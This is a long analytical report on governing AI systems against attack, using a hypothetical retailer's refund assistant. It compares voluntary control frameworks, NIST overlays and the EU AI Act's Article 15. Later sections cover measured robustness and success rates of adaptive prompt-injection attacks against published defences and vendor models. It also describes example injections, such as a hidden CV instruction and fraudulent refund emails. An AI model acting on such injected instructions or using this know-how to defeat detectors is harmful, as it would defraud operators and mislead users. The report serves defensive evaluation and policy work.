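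Defence against attack is a small part of the framework. Six of the 93 controls are in the security domain, and Saxton refers readers to specialist control sets for the detail. Five further criteria apply to organisations that use agents. They cover a record of what each agent can act on, threat modelling and testing before release, a log of every action, and a means of stopping an agent at once. A person must also approve "consequential actions", so the retailer has to decide whether a €190 refund counts as one. The assessment covers all or part of an organisation, with sampling where there are many uses of AI, and Saxton states that it does not test any single system.

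Saxton has also cross-referenced the controls to 13 outside publications. In Saxton's *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), controls at Level 3 directly meet 48 of the standard's 65 items, or 74%, and partly meet the other 17. For the NIST framework, Saxton counts 47 direct and 25 partial matches out of 72 items, so 65% are direct. The share of direct matches is lowest for the law. Saxton's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists 31 items, with 17 direct matches (55%), 13 partial matches and one item that Saxton deliberately left out.

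These tallies could save a company from answering the same question three times, and Saxton openly notes gaps. For example, the framework has no control that requires planned monitoring of the risk management process between audits. But the tallies depend on one person's judgement. Saxton drafted the mappings with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed them the next day, which is little time for the 168 items in these three documents alone. An outside reviewer is now sampling the most important cross-references. A direct match also means only that two texts require the same thing. If both require testing without specifying how much, the retailer still won't know how much to do.

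### NIST's control overlays

NIST is preparing a list that starts from the attacks. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains the security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use, and an overlay (in a different sense from EC-Council's) adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

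In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline that shows the method. The drafters match attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. They identify which of these controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has adopted NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. They then adapt the controls to the use in question, and each entry gives the identifiers of the attacks it addresses.

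The outline discusses 11 example controls for predictive AI. Six are outside the moderate baseline, so a company with good ordinary security might have fewer than half of them. The entry on least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires, also covers AI agents and recommends that each service have its own identity. Under this rule, the refund assistant would have an account that could only look up orders and pay refunds under €200. An attacker who took complete control of the assistant still could not change a customer's password.

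NIST's outline is no firmer than ADG about the result a model has to reach. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models "unless they meet the organization-defined quality metrics". The template for each control also has no line for an owner or evidence. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme that handles both, which is reasonable for a federal agency but less so for a mid-sized retailer.

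The project is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed no public draft, and the latest text available was the January outline. The update changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

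The retailer would mainly want the volumes on generative AI and on agents, which NIST scheduled after the one on predictive AI. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. In the meantime, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation MITRE offer a similar resource, the SAFE-AI framework. It helps organisations choose and assess controls by combining NIST's standards with the attacks listed in MITRE ATLAS.

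### Box-ticking and controls that nobody owns

The familiar objection to fixed lists is that once an auditor will accept a certain document, staff have a reason to produce it with as little effort as possible.

MC-3 in ADG, for example, requires the organisation to separate deployment, validation and approval, but the evidence is a chart showing that no single function holds all three roles. Engineers could build the refund assistant and test it themselves, finance could approve it, and the chart would still meet the evidence requirement. An auditor who checked only the evidence column would therefore accept an arrangement that the control is meant to prevent.

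Attackers make this worse because they can read the lists too. A fraudster who guesses that the testers checked OWASP's ten risks one at a time might send an email that combines two of them.

Defenders of lists reply that a control nobody owns does not get carried out. EC-Council doesn't compare organisations that assign owners with those that don't, so these defenders are relying on reasoning and experience rather than data. Their reasoning is persuasive for a control like the refund ceiling. Everyone agrees the limit is useful, and it fails only because no one remembers to restore it. An owner and an expiry date would probably fix that with almost no effort. The same reasoning applies to the switch that stops the assistant on a Saturday night.

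Attack testing is different, because a team can carry it out exactly as described and learn very little. An owner, a signature and a date are good evidence that the test took place (operating effectiveness), but little evidence that 50 emails written by the retailer's own staff could have revealed what a determined fraudster would find (design effectiveness). The box-ticking objection is therefore strongest for attack testing, the control that matters most against attackers, even though the reply to it holds up well for the simple limits around that control.

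EC-Council could narrow the gap by requiring the MC-4 report to state who attacked the system, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and what threshold the council had set beforehand. The council would still have to decide what the threshold should be, but readers could recognize a weak test, such as one that used only 50 feeble emails.

The retailer could still decline to write such a report, since ADG, Saxton's framework and NIST's overlays are all voluntary. If it is under pressure to launch, it can also stay within the framework by entering an exception to MC-4 in its register and having its own council approve it, then let the untested assistant start paying refunds.

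## The view that the law should fix the tiers and the duties

Supporters of legal tiers expect that a company under pressure to launch will rate its own systems as low-risk, just as it may excuse them from testing. They can expect this even of honest managers, because the product owner who rates the refund assistant knows what a delay in December would cost but can only guess at the cost of a fraud that may never happen.

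They also argue that legislators have to set minimum controls for a system because some people outside the company cannot negotiate them. An insurer can demand attack test results before it signs a contract, but a shopper whose order history leaks to a stranger never had that chance, and a job applicant may not even know that software sorts the applications. The argument is weaker for the refunds themselves, because the retailer loses its own money when a fraudster succeeds and so has a reason to take care without a law.

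The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to put this view into practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Systems in it | What follows |
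|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | A ban |
| High | Uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or judging loan applications | Duties on design, testing, records and human oversight |
| Limited | Systems such as chatbots that deal directly with people, and systems that generate content | Duties of transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI |
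| Minimal or none | Everything else, such as spam filters | No duties attached to the level |

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for an AI system to become high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

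The refund assistant is on neither list. It is not a safety component, and the Omnibus now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters like user assistance, service efficiency and convenience. Annex III doesn't list paying refunds either. The retailer therefore has only light duties under the Act, mainly to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI and to support its staff's understanding of AI. If the retailer added a tool to check shoppers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments, that tool would probably be high-risk, even with a credit limit of €50.

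Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already done, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before launch, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to the authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to document.

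All four conditions describe what the provider intends the system to do. Suppose the retailer uses a language model to rearrange job applications into a standard layout, which looks like a narrow procedural task. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model adds "outstanding candidate" to the summary that the recruiter reads. The system has influenced a hiring decision, though its intended purpose hasn't changed. A careful provider might consider this kind of attack under the general test of significant risk, but none of the four conditions mentions it.

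The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification first on whether the system counts as AI and on its intended purpose, as the provider specifies it. A provider that wants a lower risk rating could therefore still try to get one by describing its system modestly. To deter this, authorities can examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

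Companies also had to wait for help with borderline cases. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, with a consultation open until 23 July.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the definition of a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The retailer built the refund assistant around the vendor's model, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so the retailer is probably both provider and deployer. The vendor is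 the provider of a general-purpose AI model, for which the Act has a separate set of duties.

The difference becomes expensive once a system is high-risk. If the retailer builds a second assistant on the same model to rank job applicants, it must, as provider, meet seven essential requirements covering risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment before launch, register the system, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents.

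A company that bought a finished hiring assistant would have only a deployer's duties. It would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. Resistance to attack is mostly the provider's job, though the deployer is better placed to notice if three applicants with identical hidden text all reach the top of the list.

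The retailer can't meet its duties without the vendor's help. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The current wording names AI models, and the Omnibus made breaches subject to fines. EC-Council recommends such contract clauses to everybody, but the law requires them only for high-risk systems.

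Under another rule, a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to screen job applications, becomes the new provider. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the company targeted access for testing, which would be very useful to an attack tester. However, this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, so a vendor can avoid it by adding a sentence to its terms.

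### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The duty to resist attacks is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, whose text the Omnibus left alone. It has five paragraphs.

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no number for that level and no method for finding one.

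Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The Commission is to do this with bodies such as metrology authorities, which maintain units and measurement standards. The paragraph doesn't name cybersecurity, which is where the Act covers deliberate attacks.

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for and that users can expect. A buyer of the hiring assistant should therefore receive some statement about attacks. But the Act doesn't specify a unit for this statement, so one provider might report an attack success rate and another might write "high".

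Article 15(4), which deals with accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Something similar went wrong with Microsoft's Tay, although Tay's users caused it deliberately.

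Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

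The law requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but simply "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, the standard for attacks is stricter. Vassilev and colleagues found no complete defence against prompt injection, so no provider of a language model could literally meet that standard. Authorities will presumably rely on the law's next sentence, which calls only for solutions appropriate to the risk.

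The paragraph doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake. The words "unauthorised third parties" are harder to apply, because a job applicant has permission to upload a CV, just as a customer has permission to email the refund assistant. The sensible reading is that permission to submit a document doesn't include permission to rewrite the ranking, but a provider trying to avoid a fine could dispute that.

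The five verbs in Article 15(5) (prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for) are probably its best part, because they suit an attack that no filter reliably stops. A provider that only screened inputs would meet only one of the five requirements. An alarm that goes off when several CVs contain the same invisible text would be detection, and a switch that sends all applications back to human recruiters would be a response.

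*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. For someone planning a test, the main shortcoming is that the duty in Article 15 has no threat model. The retailer cannot tell from the article whether its hiring assistant must withstand an applicant who spends ten minutes trying to trick the software or a company that sells CVs guaranteed to beat it.

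A provider may be able to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under that act and meets its conditions, the authorities treat it as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

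### When a provider may assess itself

In a conformity assessment, the provider demonstrates before launch that a high-risk system meets the essential requirements. The procedure depends on why the system is classified as high-risk.

- **Most of Annex III.** For seven of the eight areas, including employment and credit, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider takes part.
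- **Biometrics.** The provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.
- **Annex I products.** The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of it. If that law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards skip the outside assessor, they must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

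So the retailer could certify its own hiring assistant. This seems at odds with the case for legal tiers, which began from the suspicion that companies judge themselves too leniently. Supporters can reply that self-assessment under a law differs from self-assessment under a voluntary framework. An authority can demand the file and fine a provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). A manager who signs a declaration under those conditions will probably read the test report first. But the authority usually gets involved after the launch, and perhaps after an attack.

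Outside assessors also need the right skills. The Omnibus added a list of codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body may assess, including one for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". Long experience with medical devices therefore doesn't by itself show that an assessor understands a system that acts through tools.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the vendor replaces the model behind the hiring assistant and hidden instructions start to work twice as often, the retailer may well need a new assessment. It would have to rerun the attack tests to find out.

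### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Because the essential requirements are so general, the EU relies on standards bodies for the detail. The Commission requests a standard, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission may then cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show for itself that it meets the requirements.

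The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it began to apply. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament briefing lists one harmonised standard as of that month, with the rest still in development.

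EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 but has a narrower aim. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the October 2025 draft, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and a note excludes customers' expectations, which count under ISO 9001. The provider must identify the legal requirements for each system, review them systematically and write a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, it chooses harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, its own technical solutions or a combination of these.

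The draft's management chapter covers roles and authorities. The underlying legal duty is in Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each part of the quality system. Article 17 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because somebody must be responsible for testing in particular, but it does not require a named owner for every control.

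The provider has to document its processes and procedures as well as its strategy. The draft's definition of documented information includes "evidence of compliance and results achieved", so a file containing only policies would be incomplete. Article 17 also requires written procedures for tests before, during and after development, including how often to run them. The Act requires providers to keep their main documentation for ten years. If an applicant complains in 2031 about a ranking from 2028, the retailer should still be able to produce the test report.

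The citation does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15, however. Following EN 18286 gives a retailer a presumption that its quality system is lawful, but not that its hiring assistant can withstand a hostile CV. That second presumption would have to come from other standards, such as the planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

CEN and CENELEC circulated a separate draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft has chapters on test plans, test reports, the order in which to apply risk controls, and how to evaluate the remaining risk. It counts intentional misuse as a form of foreseeable misuse, so attacks belong in the analysis. A company would still have to decide for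 itself how many successful attacks are too many, though an authority could now question its decision.

The draft also differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in whose risks it covers. It addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Even if refund assistants were high-risk, the €100,000 that a fraudster took from the retailer would matter under this standard only if the loss affected people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

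Standards committees are an awkward place to settle tiers and duties if the aim was to protect people who cannot negotiate. A job applicant can vote for the legislators who wrote "appropriate level", but has no vote in the committee that decides what the phrase means. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the organisations that write these standards more open.

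### Why the high-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the European Parliament and Council blame delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities. They say that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than was justified.

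Some systems get a longer delay, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model share the exemption. The retailer could launch its hiring assistant in November 2027 and have no Article 15 duty until it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption is a poor arrangement for resistance to attack, because attackers can spend years studying a system whose design stays the same. The vendor's updates may end the exemption early if a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

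Supporters of legal tiers can fairly answer that a duty protects no one if nobody knows how to meet it, and that assessments done in 2026 without standards or assessors would have been mostly paperwork. But the Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, only nine days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, and waiting for a postponement turned out to be the right decision.

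### Legal certainty and the risk of attack

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Critics of assigning tiers by list can point out that Annex III mostly captures severity. It includes credit checks and job applications because mistakes there can damage someone's life. The likelihood of an attack depends on other things, such as whether strangers can send the system text, what its tools can do and how much an attacker stands to gain. The refund assistant scores badly on all three but is outside the high-risk tier. That tier probably does include a hiring tool that reads only forms completed by the company's own recruiters, though such a tool is much harder to attack.

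Defenders of the list point out that a company can read Annex III before it writes any code, budget for the duties and tell its investors. If the tier depended on measured resistance, the company would learn its tier only after building the system, and could lose it whenever someone published a new attack. It would also have a reason to test weakly, because a weak test would earn a lower tier. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the cause was a rival's hidden instruction or an ordinary bug, so it makes sense for the basic duties to apply whether or not there is an attacker.

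The law provides less certainty than this suggests, because its dates were changed late, its guidelines were late, and a system's classification depends on the provider's own description. The Commission can update the list in Annex III without new legislation, but it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and customer refunds do not obviously fit any of them.

The list seems reasonable for deciding who owes duties to the public, but bad for deciding which systems need attack testing. The retailer's assistant could be attacked even though it is not in Annex III. Other laws may also apply. For instance, EU data protection law requires suitable security for the order histories whatever tier the assistant is in.

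One part of the Act already makes a system's tier depend partly on how well its safeguards hold. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Authorities judging the safeguards must consider foreseeable attempts to get round them. An image generator could therefore be banned because a simple trick defeats its safeguards, while another with the same intended purpose remains legal. The European Parliament and Council did not specify how often the trick has to work before the outcome counts as reproducible.

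## The view that governance should rest on measured resistance to attack

Testers can measure how often a trick works. Supporters of the fourth view think this measurement should decide whether a system goes live, and that policies, registers and signatures matter much less. The retailer would write down in advance a limit on how many hostile emails may get a refund out of the assistant. Capable testers would then attack the assistant, and it would stay offline if they exceeded that limit. They would repeat the test whenever the vendor or the retailer made an important change.

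Supporters of this view object that paperwork can look the same for a strong system and a weak one, which is how the certified retailer could still lose €100,000. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard points out that a board can approve an AI policy and a committee can review a register of systems without anyone having shown that the controls work. The point holds even though Beard is a consultant at LRQA, which sells security testing.

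AI systems also need their own kind of test, because nobody can check a model's parameters the way a programmer checks source code. *Security of AI-Systems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, warns that software testing methods do not carry over directly to AI and that ordinary IT security cannot fully protect AI systems.

### What a threat model fixes

A report that 2% of attacks succeeded means little without the threat model, which describes the attacker. For the refund assistant, this might be someone who wants an unearned refund, has read the public returns policy but not the system prompt, can send emails from ten accounts and read the replies, and will give up after two days. Changing any of these details can change the success rate. Testers who have seen the system prompt will probably find a weakness sooner, and testers with a month will find more than testers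 with an afternoon.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. A black-box attacker can only send queries, and sees either the model's scores for each possible output or just the finished text. The retailer's fraudster normally sees only the finished text. But if the retailer had built the assistant on a model that anyone can download, the fraudster could practise on a copy with white-box access, so the choice of vendor is part of the threat model.

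Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption comes from a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. They make the second because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much it costs to break. The retailer cares about that cost because a fraudster gains at most €200 per payment. It should therefore check how much a researcher's attacker could spend before using the researcher's figure.

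### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the usual measure for a system that sorts inputs into classes. It is the share of inputs the system still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within stated limits. Suppose the retailer's fraud filter correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 sample emails, an ordinary accuracy of 95%. An attacker then rewords the emails without changing what they claim. If 760 stay correctly classified under every permitted rewording, robust accuracy is 76%. In symbols, for a classifier *f*, this is the share of inputs *x* with correct label *y* for which *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every permitted version *x′* of *x*, including *x* itself.

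Testers cannot try every rewording of an email, so they run the best attack they have and count the emails the filter still classifies correctly. A better attack might fool the filter on more emails, but the ones the filter has already misclassified would still count as failures. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Agents such as the refund assistant have no single correct output, so testers define a bad event, such as a payment the policy forbids, and report the attack success rate. This can be a share of attempts or a share of attacked cases. The two can differ greatly, and a vendor could truthfully publish either. In the filter example, the attacker turned 190 of the 950 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 20% by case. If the attacker made 50 attempts on each of the 950 emails and succeeded once on each of those 190, the rate by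 attempt is 190 out of 47,500, or 0.4%.

### How repeated attempts add up

The earlier calculation for a fraudster whose emails each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success applies to any success rate *p*. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an even chance in 69. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance to about 693. That is a real improvement against someone typing emails by hand, but a script can send that many in an hour.

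By the same formula, if the true success rate were 5.8%, 50 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. So even if none of the retailer's 50 test emails works, the retailer can't rule out with 95% confidence a rate of nearly 6%, at which a fraudster would succeed about once in 17 attempts. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only if the fraudster's emails resembled the testers'.

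Real attempts are seldom independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and alert staff can end a series early by blocking an account after its fifth strange email. Some targets are also easier than others. If one assistant gives in to 20% of attempts and another never does, 100 attempts will almost certainly break the first but never the second. Applying the formula to their average rate of 10% would wrongly predict that 100 attempts will almost certainly break either one.

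Published results show this pattern. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the company describes the model and its safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a later test of the same kind, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so three scenarios probably resisted all 200 attempts while others were breached quickly. The retailer can't tell from such an average which kind of scenario its own assistant resembles.

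### Certified robustness

Certification proves that no alteration below a certain size can change a classifier's answer, which avoids the search for ever better attacks. One well-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's predictions, according to an open textbook from eCampusOntario. Researchers have applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

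Suppose the retailer uses an image classifier to judge whether a photographed kettle is damaged. Smoothing works as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier judges each copy, and the most common answer becomes the official one.
3. The software estimates *p*, the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. It uses a cautious low estimate, because it has seen only a sample of copies.
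4. If *p* is above one half, no alteration shorter than *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can change the official answer.

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

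The formula comes from the worst case. For a given *p*, the classifier whose vote an attacker can change most easily has a flat boundary between "damaged" and "intact". If 90% of the noisy copies land on the "damaged" side, the photograph must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from that boundary. As the attacker shifts the photograph straight towards the boundary, the majority for "damaged" shrinks, and the vote is tied only when the photograph reaches it. With any other classifier that has the same *p*, the attacker has to shift the photograph at least as far.

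The proof is valid, but it covers only very small changes. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-level scale. A sticker that takes 1,000 of those values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 32, fifty times the certified limit. More noise can raise the limit, but it also makes the kettle harder to recognise.

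The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the classifier wrongly judges an intact kettle to be damaged, the proof shows only that the mistake is stable. And if the customer edited the photograph before sending it, the certificate applies to the edited version.

The method is of almost no use for the refund assistant. Engineers can't add Gaussian noise to the words of an email as they can to pixels, and an added sentence about a supervisor's approval isn't a small change in any sense the method can use. Finding out how the assistant handles hostile emails still requires attacking it.

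### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce things its developer has forbidden. The developers of most defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

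The researchers instead tailored their attacks to each defence. They used three kinds of automated method that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and improve on it. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and checked successful attacks by hand because the models that usually grade such tests can also be fooled. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection, as shares of test cases.

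| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for all three |
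| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model a second time on a harmless task and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors succeeded every time. The human figure is collective, so only one of hundreds of people had to succeed. It therefore overstates how well individuals did, but an online shop also faces many attackers.

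Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates can't be compared between defences because the tests differed. They gave their attackers generous resources, and they accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of what the retailer receives. But the study seriously undermines any approval process that accepts a developer's own figure. A manager who approved MetaSecAlign because 2% of attacks got through would have been badly wrong about attackers who adapted, who succeeded 96% of the time.

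### Current prompt-injection results

Developers have started to publish tests of this kind for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in good results, but the security company Gray Swan built the fixed benchmark and the adaptive attacker, and the card includes some unfavourable results.

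The fixed benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that the other developers' models may or may not have had extra safeguards on.

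For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained attack software called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
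|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but did much worse against the stronger one. A company that relied on the first test would have bought the wrong model for resisting a determined attacker.

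The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the number of scenarios with at least one breach fell only from 38 to 36, because an attacker with 200 attempts can fail most of the time and still get through. The probes would help the retailer far more if it also blocked senders after a few suspicious emails.

The results also depend on what counts as the system. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the software can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have missed every breach found in the system that customers use.

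Anthropic considers the Shade tests deliberately harsh because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This is reasonable, but a fraudster can learn a lot about the refund assistant just by emailing it.

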